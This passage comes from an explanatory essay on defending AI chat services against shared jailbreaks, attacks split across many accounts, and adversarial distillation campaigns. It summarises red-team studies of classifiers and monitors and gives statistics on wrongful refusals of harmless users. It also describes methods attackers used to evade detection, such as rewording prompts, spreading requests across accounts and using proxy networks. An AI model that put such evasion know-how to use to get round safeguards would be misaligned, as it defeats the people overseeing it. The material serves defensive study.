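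This separation also reduces the conflict between speed and safety. A wrong block on one fingerprint affects one text, and the operator can let it expire after a few hours, whereas a bad training update can affect every user and may take weeks to notice. It makes sense to block a suspicious text within minutes but wait before training on it, so there is time to check who reported it and what they reported.

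A mail operator may not have to decide immediately. Holding a message for ten minutes while someone reads a copy would stop about 17,000 further deliveries in the ten-hour campaign, and if the message turns out to be a newsletter, its subscribers receive it slightly late. A chat user expects an answer within seconds, so the service has to answer or refuse before anyone can check. Until someone corrects it, a mistaken block will turn away innocent users who paste the same prompt.

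## The same harmful prompt from many chat users

A jailbreak is usually plain text, so anyone who finds one can post it, and anyone who reads the post can paste it into the same chat service. Finding a jailbreak may take days, but copying it takes a few seconds and doesn't require understanding why it works. Many jailbreaks also leave space for a request, so different users can attach different questions to the same text.

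### How a jailbreak spreads

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the first year of this sharing. Between December 2022 and December 2023, they collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

Most people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. That is about 250 prompts, so 3.5% of the accounts may have supplied up to 18% of the collection.

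The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families of similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. These lasted 42 days on average and came from two accounts, while the larger families lasted 208 days and came from 24. Shen and colleagues suspect that effective prompts spread further and attract more variants. This is plausible, but a family with more posts will also tend to have more authors and a longer recorded life by chance alone.

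New families usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to post prompts publicly. An operator who watches only public forums may therefore learn of a jailbreak months after people start using it.

A prompt can also stay online after it has stopped working. Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the tested prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But light rewording raised the success rate of the most effective ones from 48% to 86%, which suggests that the new safeguard relied partly on the prompts' exact wording.

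Some websites also helped users find jailbreaks that worked. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, which ran from early 2023 to 2024. Users uploaded prompts, others voted on whether they worked, and the site listed the most popular first. Visitors in effect carried out a test set attack together, since each could try a few prompts and everyone could see the results.

These figures come from the early years of chat services and do not show how much sharing happens now. More recently, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) measured reuse by the same attackers. In the study, six red-teamers, people who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses, made more than 100,000 attacks over two months. They used 1,159 user IDs but kept reusing variants of the same attacks when they switched to a new ID.

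### How harm depends on the number of copies

If a jailbreak makes a chat model write scam messages, a thousand answers do roughly a thousand times as much harm as one. But with detailed instructions for a chemical weapon, the first answer may do most of the harm, because someone who already has the instructions gains little from a second copy.

Suppose people use the same jailbreak 1,000 times, and every use would succeed without a defence:

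| What the defence does | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks each use independently with 95% probability | 50 | practically 100% |
| Misses the first ten uses, then blocks the rest | 10 | 100% |
| Blocks every use with 90% probability, or else none | 100 | 10% |

The second defence is best against scams because it allows the fewest successes. The third allows the most successes on average, but it is the only one with a good chance of preventing the first, so it is best against dangerous instructions.

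An operator can therefore tolerate some early scam messages if updates follow quickly, as in rapid response to jailbreaks. To keep dangerous instructions from getting out, the safeguards have to stop a jailbreak that nobody has reported yet, before the user can read the answer. They can be stricter if the subject is narrow enough that few legitimate users ask about it.

Blocking a jailbreak late still has some value when many users share it. Each user's first answer does most of the harm that comes from that user, but a late block can still keep others from getting an answer at all. If 1,000 people use a shared prompt to get the same instructions, 1,000 people could act on them, although most never would.

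An attacker may also need more than one answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up in a complex technical process. If a jailbreak has an independent 80% chance of working on each question, someone who needs ten answers and can't retry will get all ten only 11% of the time. The paper therefore focuses on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions about a subject. These are also the most useful jailbreaks to share, because the next user probably has a different question.

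### Classifiers around the model

The first obstacle to a shared jailbreak is the model's training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training, so operators add classifiers. In the system that Sharma and colleagues built at Anthropic, one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The second can stop the answer partway, so it may catch a harmful answer even if the first missed the jailbreak.

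Both classifiers learn from artificial examples. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model produces prompts and answers of each kind. Translation, paraphrasing and simulated jailbreaks add variety. To cover a new subject, the developers edit the list and generate new examples.

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a programme that paid up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. No one got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model gave, and no one got more than six with a similar level of detail. One report seemed to succeed only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had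 flagged an answer.

The prototype refused far too many legitimate requests to be practical for normal use. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds it had not seen in training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It increased the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. These figures came from automated tests, so the 3,000 hours of human attacks are not evidence about this version.

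As in a test set attack, forum users can discard the jailbreaks that fail and share the few that work, so an average of 95% is a poor guide to how a shared jailbreak will perform.

Further testing showed that an answer can look harmless to a classifier that has not seen the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the growing answer together. The paper then reduced the computation needed by adding a small classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one.

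Red-teamers attacked each system with eight questions. The table counts the jailbreaks that got more than five answers with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Red-team queries | Successful jailbreaks | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

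There were too few successes for a firm comparison. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 successes about a quarter of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions at half detail against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours of work by the participants' own estimates. Only one did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. That would discourage many people working alone, but it is much less of an obstacle once someone shares the result, because 100 hours divided among 10,000 users is 36 seconds each.

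No participant found a jailbreak that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system adds linear probes, very small classifiers that use numbers the chat model already computes while writing its answer. One probe screens all traffic, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no one got all eight answers with a level of detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

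When the final system ran on real traffic without blocking anything, it flagged 0.05% of it, or 500 per million, compared with 3,800 additional refusals per million for the 2025 version. The final system uses a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier, which used about 50% more than the separate classifiers. It therefore uses roughly a 27th as much computing power as the separate classifiers.

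These are large improvements, but both studies tested only questions about weapons. The results don't show how well such classifiers would stop scam messages, which often look like ordinary business e-mails.

### Looking across conversations

A classifier that processes one conversation at a time cannot distinguish a prompt sent by one person from a prompt sent by thousands. *Clio* describes an Anthropic tool that compares conversations by their summaries. A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done. The tool converts these summaries to embeddings and groups those that are close together. Another model call gives each group a title and a summary for staff to read.

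On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reproduced the correct categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so an operator could afford to do it regularly. Because Clio groups conversations by their summaries, it could put two copies of the same jailbreak in different groups if the users attached very different questions.

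Besides the accounts that generated search-engine keywords, Anthropic found a large group of accounts that used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. The company says it generally does not remove an account for a single violation of this kind, but it removed these because an investigation found they were coordinating. Clio also led staff to several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. A reseller's account can carry requests from many strangers, so even an account's complete history may not be the history of one person.

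Clio has several privacy protections for general research. The model leaves personal details out of the summaries, the tool discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model call checks the remaining summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too small a group. A minimum number of accounts protects people only if the accounts have different owners. Someone with enough Sybil accounts could add conversations to a small group until it passed the minimum.

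Safety investigations have fewer privacy protections. Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. It has to do this to act against the accounts, but authorised employees may then read the conversations of innocent users who ended up in a suspicious group. Anthropic limits access to a small number of staff and excludes some customers whose contracts forbid storing their data. Excluding these customers protects their privacy but leaves a gap in what the tool can detect.

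Investigators can learn more by combining conversations with evidence from outside the service. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned. One group produced comments and pictures blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other produced comments and cartoons criticising US tariffs. A request for a short comment about electricity prices is harmless by itself, and many Americans do blame data centres for higher bills.

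The operators wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for English text and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Many honest users do the same, so this doesn't prove deception. The work reports that members of the first group uploaded for editing were stronger evidence. They described how to build convincing social media accounts and keep platforms from noticing coordination. OpenAI also found the generated text and pictures on X, posted by accounts that seemed to be fake.

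OpenAI could not establish which institution the second group's operators worked for. It linked their posts to a wider network on X partly because accounts reposted one another and quoted the same unrelated post within hours. Most posts from both campaigns got little or no response. The report shows that such investigations can find a campaign, but not how often they miss one. It also doesn't give the number of ChatGPT accounts OpenAI banned or how many of those bans were mistaken.

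Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that the company chose because they were unusual. In one, several criminal groups used different tools and seemed unconnected, but investigators concluded from their methods and aims that they were part of the same operation. The criminals had also stolen keys that give programs access to AI services, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks. If an operator identifies users by such keys, the activity appears under the victim's name, and closing the account would punish the victim.

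These investigations intrude on privacy more than an automatic classifier does. A classifier processes every message but can do so without keeping a history or showing the message to anyone. An investigator may need to read months of prompts and uploaded files and connect them to a person's social media accounts.

### Requests spread over sessions and accounts

An attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. The 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues tests whether a monitor can recognise such an attacker from the questions taken together. Their monitor keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and has a language model judge them as a set.

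The measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Judging prompts as a set instead of one at a time raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large general model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for the task. False positives rose sharply when harmful questions made up a small share of a user's prompts. The test assumes that the operator can trace all of a person's questions to that person.

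The 2026 monitor from Brown and colleagues also compares accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other users. Once a group has enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the worst of them together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of traffic passes with almost no added delay.

The researchers hid cyberattack exercises, each split among many accounts, in ordinary traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its requests:

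| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

The comparison across accounts helps, but 1.5% is a high rate of wrongful refusals. In a test with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, it means refusing about 400 harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones. A real service would probably have a much larger share of harmless traffic. The rate is also about 30 times the share of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged, although that system targets something narrower.

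In the red-team exercise, the monitor also became more likely to flag ordinary jailbreaks as similar attempts accumulated in other sessions. A longer history within one conversation helped only up to a point. This is encouraging for detecting shared jailbreaks, because each new user who pastes one adds to the evidence. But the harmless traffic in the main experiment came from coding and web tasks, so the table doesn't count wrongful refusals of people who tried a well-known jailbreak out of curiosity.

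A monitor can also recognise a harmful conversation too late. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor versions on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, language models that can act through tools such as e-mail. The best version reached an AUC of 0.95 on tasks split into innocent-looking requests. But every monitor did poorly on split tasks when Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A late alarm may still be useful for closing a scammer's account, but it comes too late to withhold instructions that someone has already read. The benchmark covers only single conversations, so it does not test whether a monitor can connect several accounts.

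### Coordinated accounts and curious users

Thousands of unconnected users may paste a popular jailbreak into the same service, many of them only out of curiosity. Matching prompts by meaning can also catch other innocent users. Shen and colleagues found that the embeddings of most jailbreaks were close to those of ordinary prompts that ask the model to play a character.

Better text analysis cannot always tell these users from a coordinated group. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, prove that a group that pools its answers and a set of independent users can send exactly the same visible requests.

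The operator can still refuse to answer the prompt without knowing which accounts are working together. Suppose 10,000 accounts send a popular jailbreak in a week, and one actor controls 50 of them. If the operator refuses all 10,000 requests, a curious user loses one answer. Banning every account would also stop the actor, but 99.5% of the banned accounts would belong to other people.

To ban only the coordinated accounts, the operator needs evidence other than the shared text, such as a common payment card or a burst of registrations from one network. If such a sign appears in 80% of the actor's accounts and 0.1% of the others, banning every account that has it would catch 40 of the actor's accounts and about ten that belong to someone else. One in five bans would still be wrong, so someone should check what those accounts asked for, and what they did after the refusal, before closing them.

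## Extraction campaigns run through thousands of accounts

An operator can refuse a jailbreak no matter who sends it, but can't do the same with distillation prompts, because most of them are requests that the service exists to answer. The operator first has to identify which accounts belong to the campaign, then decide what to do about them.

In distillation, a developer sends tasks, such as programming problems, to a strong model (the teacher) and trains a weaker model (the student) to give similar answers. The teacher can also write new tasks or grade the student's answers. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats such authorised uses as legitimate. It warns about adversarial distillation, which is done without the provider's permission and can copy a model's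 abilities without its safeguards. Several of the campaigns below targeted the hidden reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is especially useful for training another model.

Someone who wants dangerous instructions may need only one answer, whereas a distiller needs a great many, and each adds a little. Stopping a campaign halfway therefore still deprives the distiller of much of the data.

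### Harmless one at a time

The data-analysis prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 example arrived in tens of thousands of variations, but a student or market researcher might well send the same prompt. If 50,000 variations came from 500 accounts, each account would have sent an average of 100, about as many as a busy analyst might send in a week or two. A classifier that checks one prompt at a time has no reason to flag any of them, and a person who read one account's whole history might not notice anything unusual either.

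Some campaigns used requests from real customers. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The customers saw Claude's answers and thought Kimi had written them, while Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did the same with selected customers. Because the customers wrote these prompts in good faith, no analysis of the wording could distinguish them from honest requests.

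### Requests per account

In February, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be about seven a day if the campaigns lasted three months. Anthropic did not say how long they lasted.

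The September figures are much larger. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed another 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign that began in early July. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, the company counted 16,000 requests with a telltale pattern, sent by more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI then found related activity across a cluster of more than 15,000 users and stopped it by 28 July.

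Google's Gemini received over 100,000 requests in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. At its peak rate, Alibaba's campaign would have sent that many in about 48 minutes.

For five of these episodes, the companies gave enough detail to work out a daily average per account:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account per day |
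|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot's customers, ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's case, two days | 16,000 | over 4,000 | about 2 |

(The Zhipu figure assumes that the 273 accounts sent all of the requests in that row. Anthropic attributed over three million exchanges to the company in the same period.)

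At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. A person typing could not keep up that rate, but a program could. A coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software, can make several hundred requests in a working day for one honest programmer.

In OpenAI's case, the users averaged four matching requests each over two days. No ordinary rate limit would have caught them, since almost everyone who regularly uses a chat service sends more than that. Those users may also have sent other requests, because OpenAI counted only the ones that matched the pattern.

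A distiller can't easily match Alibaba's volume at such a low rate per account, because three million requests a day at two per account would take 1.5 million accounts. A very large campaign therefore has to use either accounts that each send many requests or an enormous number that each send few, and both leave traces.

### Proxy networks

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Companies there get it through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell access. Anthropic reports that these services use false identities, stolen payment cards and keys stolen from legitimate customers. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

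According to Anthropic, one service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Suppose 20,000 accounts each send 100 requests a day, ten of them for the distiller. Nine tenths of each account's history is then ordinary and varied, so a rule that flags accounts with a single narrow focus finds none, even though the network sends 200,000 of the distiller's requests a day.

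An account in such a network may also serve more than one distiller, so finding the network doesn't show who sent each request. Alibaba used two main pools of accounts, and Anthropic found that some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Some companies get the data without sending the requests themselves. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other applications. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic believes it did so to collect its customers' exchanges. The requests in these cases come from many people with different interests, so they may not have a repeated structure or narrow focus. The provider can look for the reseller, but a reseller that keeps transcripts may behave the same way as one that doesn't.

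### Evidence that links accounts

The most obvious sign of an extraction campaign is repeated structure, such as thousands of prompts built from one template. This is weak evidence by itself because many businesses use templates. An insurer might send the same instructions with 50,000 different claims, and its requests would be as repetitive and narrowly focused as a distiller's. But the insurer would have little reason to spread them across hundreds of accounts under different names, so one template shared by many supposedly unrelated customers is more suspicious than either sign alone.

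A provider can link the accounts by comparing their payment details and timing. In DeepSeek's February campaign, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and synchronised traffic. The timing suggested that a program was dividing one stream of work among the accounts, which increases the total speed and keeps the work going if one account fails.

Shared infrastructure is a third kind of evidence. Accounts may connect from related internet addresses or send requests with the same technical details, which the sending software adds automatically. These details can stay the same even if a distiller uses a language model to reword every prompt.

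When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Honest customers also try new models, but they decide separately, and many take weeks to switch, especially if they have to test their own software first.

Combining several signs helps less than a simple calculation suggests. Suppose 1% of honest accounts share a payment card with other accounts, 1% share an internet address with many others, and 1% mostly use one template. If the signs were independent, one honest account in a million would show all three, so ten million honest accounts would produce ten false matches. But the employees of one company may share the card, the office network and the template. A single company with 500 such accounts would produce 500 false matches, 50 times the predicted number.

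Identifying who is behind a network takes further evidence. Anthropic says that technical details of the requests led it to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Other providers that had seen the same activity supported some of the attributions.

### Bans, identity checks and shared evidence

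Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop a network that has replacements ready. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. After Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together.

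Closing accounts quickly also matters, because distillers keep whatever they have collected. Anthropic has closed some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller would still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours, more than twice the number in Google's case.

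When Anthropic's systems detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the account holder to prove their identity. This is a better response to uncertain evidence than an immediate ban, because the insurer in the earlier example can pass the check and keep using the service. But people may have good reasons not to give an AI company an identity document, and those who refuse lose their accounts. In February, Anthropic also strengthened the checks for educational, security research and start-up accounts, which distillers had exploited most often.

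A provider that shares technical evidence can help others recognise the same network. Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China, first tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model, which Zhipu judged less well protected. A warning would have helped the second provider. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI shared what it learned about the July campaign with the Frontier Model Forum.

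Sharing can also spread a mistake. If one provider wrongly lists a company's network address and four others block it automatically, the company loses all five services. Providers can avoid most of this harm by treating shared evidence as a reason to review an account, not as proof.

### Altering the answers

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory, AA26-251A, about distillation by companies based in China. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024. The agencies recommend better detection, shared intelligence and, when a provider suspects malicious distillation, targeted changes to responses, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

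The mildest changes don't affect the final answer. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes a saved transcript less useful for training. Honest users who want to check how the model reached its answer also see less. The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI added a check to hold back output that might reveal hidden reasoning.

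A provider could go further and give suspected distillers worse answers, for example from a weaker model or with deliberate mistakes. A refusal reveals which accounts the provider has detected, whereas a distiller who doesn't notice the worse answers keeps paying for data that may damage the student model. Facebook similarly let suspected phishing accounts see messages that it had hidden from the intended victims.

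A deliberately poor answer harms a wrongly suspected user much more than a refusal does. A refused user knows that something went wrong and can complain or use another service, but one who receives a plausible wrong answer may put it into a contract or a company's accounts.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of distillation requests and wrongly suspects 0.1% of all others. The share of altered answers that go to honest users depends heavily on how common distillation is:

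| Distillation requests per million | Distillers' answers altered | Honest users' answers altered | Honest share of altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 53% |

Acting on a correct detection can also harm innocent people. If Anthropic had put mistakes into the answers it sent to Moonshot's accounts, Moonshot's customers would have received them. Unrelated customers of a proxy service would be harmed in the same way, although many of them know their access is unauthorised.

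Deliberate mistakes may do more harm to honest users than to distillers. A distiller collecting solutions to programming problems can run each one and throw away those that fail. Zhipu already used Claude to judge answers and clean up its training data. Someone who asks for a single spreadsheet formula is less likely to test it carefully. Mistakes are harder to filter out of essays or advice, where no program can check the result, but honest users would also find those answers hardest to check.

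It therefore seems easier to justify changes that make an answer less useful for training but no less correct. In February, Anthropic set a similar aim when it promised safeguards that would not make the service worse for legitimate customers. Visibly refusing a suspicious request and offering a way to appeal gives the distiller some information but doesn't mislead anyone.

### How much the defences have achieved

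Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports the most favourable result so far. Early evidence suggests that new methods cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the methods include tighter control over how reasoning data moves between accounts, a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

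The range is wide, since a 90% reduction leaves ten times as much data as a 99% reduction. Of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1% is about 1.5 million and 10% is about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic attributed to all three companies in February. The comparison is only rough because Anthropic measured the reduction by the amount of reasoning extracted. Anthropic also reported in September that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It didn't say how many fewer, so it is unclear whether the remaining data would be enough.

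A provider can also measure only the extraction it detects. If a distiller learns to avoid detection, the measured amount falls and it looks as if the defence has worked. The provider could pay testers to try to extract a known amount of data through accounts the detection team doesn't know about, then check what share the team missed.

Distillers do test the defences. Anthropic found that one company had sent over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to get past the safeguards. Most failed, and the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. This resembles a test set attack, in which a search is followed by repetition. The search leaves thousands of rejected requests, so a provider that notices them has a chance to fix the weakness before the larger campaign begins.

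This protection also burdens honest users. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to single requests and the errors are independent, a programmer whose software sends 860 requests a day could have up to a 58% chance of at least one wrongful block each day. Clubic reports that since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including legitimate ones. The new restrictions also forced several developers to change their software. The charge makes repeated attempts more expensive for distillers, but it also makes honest customers pay for the provider's mistakes, a problem that refunds for confirmed errors would mostly solve.

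The same article notes that the results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company doesn't know how long the defences will withstand new techniques. The defences may also have pushed distillers to other providers. Later in October, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had extensively used outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Sources cited in IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* said that Anthropic's restrictions had pushed the companies towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser. The sources were anonymous, and none of the three companies had confirmed the account. If the account is right, Anthropic's figure of 90 to 99% overstates the drop in the data that distillers collect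 across all providers.

### Disputed claims and missing evidence

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US accusations on 9 September. The ministry said they lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet. Moonshot had denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, Tom's Hardware reports. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's October claims.

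The ministry is right that the technique is common, but this doesn't address the charge about fraudulent accounts. Moonshot's denial concerns how it made one model, so it could be true even if the company had collected Claude's answers for another purpose or a later model.

Outsiders can't check most of the accusations. Johnson says OpenAI gave no technical evidence that people working for Moonshot were behind the core of the July campaign and, when asked, declined to share more for security reasons. OpenAI also said it was unclear whether all of the activity came from one actor. Tom's Hardware reports that the company didn't say how many users it linked to Moonshot or how many of the requests succeeded. The 16,000 requests are therefore attempts, not answers known to have been used for training.

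Anthropic describes its evidence in more detail but has not published logs that others could examine. Both companies have a reason to keep the exact signals secret, because publishing them would help distillers avoid detection. Both also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for limits it already supported on chip exports to China. An independent auditor with access to the logs could check the attributions without making the signals public.

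In the joint advisory, three government agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (17 November 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Reporters found that distillation from US models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with government encouragement. According to the article, distillation is not illegal and cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. The review offers some independent evidence that the practice is common, but documents like these are less useful for establishing who controlled a particular set of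 accounts.

It is unclear how much the campaigns helped the students. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the operations Anthropic described in February had a very mixed impact. It describes most distillation as fairly benign work on existing data and notes that DeepSeek's part was quite small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total, but Anthropic attributed 12.1 million to it in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many. Even so, a count of exchanges doesn't show how much a student improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers and comparing the two.

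## Limiting accounts and raising the cost of volume

Closing an account does little harm to an attacker who has another one ready. Query limits, refusal counts and detectors that keep one history per account all have this weakness, so their value depends on how hard it is to get another account.

### Why one actor can pose as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asks how a computer in a network can tell whether two others are really separate when it knows them only through their messages. He is writing about peer-to-peer systems, where members' computers store data for one another and no company keeps a list of members. Storing a file with three members protects it against one dishonest member only if the three are really separate.

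Without a trusted authority, a member can test newcomers itself or let members it has already accepted vouch for them. The test is a task that one machine cannot do twice at once, such as solving a puzzle within a time limit. Douceur shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest acceptable machine can pass as ρ members. Everyone must also take the test at the same time, because otherwise an attacker can reuse one machine to gain any number of identities, one after another.

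Vouching has a similar problem. If a newcomer needs q members to vouch for it, an attacker who has obtained q identities can vouch for as many more as they like. Even one weak machine can gain extra identities if honest members run their tests at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of q members. With 10,000 honest members and q = 50, the machine can gain 200 identities.

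Douceur concludes that large systems cannot prevent Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, without a trusted authority, because they cannot realistically ensure that all participants have nearly equal resources or test them all at once. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later covered 90 papers and found no general solution.

A mail or chat company controls its own accounts, so the proof does not apply to it directly. But the company also knows a new customer only through messages, unless a phone network, bank or government vouches for that person. Douceur warns that anyone who relies on such vouching should watch for changes elsewhere that undermine it. For example, many services text a code to each new user's phone, but vendors with thousands of SIM cards now sell those codes to anyone who wants extra accounts.

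### What another account costs

If each account costs a and may send L queries, an attacker needs m/L accounts to send m queries, at a total cost of am/L. Halving L doubles the attacker's cost but also halves the number of queries an honest user can send. Doubling a also doubles the attacker's cost, but an honest user pays the higher price only once.

With a daily limit, an account's lifetime matters as much as its price. An account that sends 500 messages a day for ten days costs a tenth as much per message as an equally priced one that the operator closes after a day. For *Social Media Manipulation 2020*, NATO StratCom COE reported 499 accounts to five platforms for confirmed manipulation, and 482 were still active five days later. Platforms may have become faster at removing such accounts since then.

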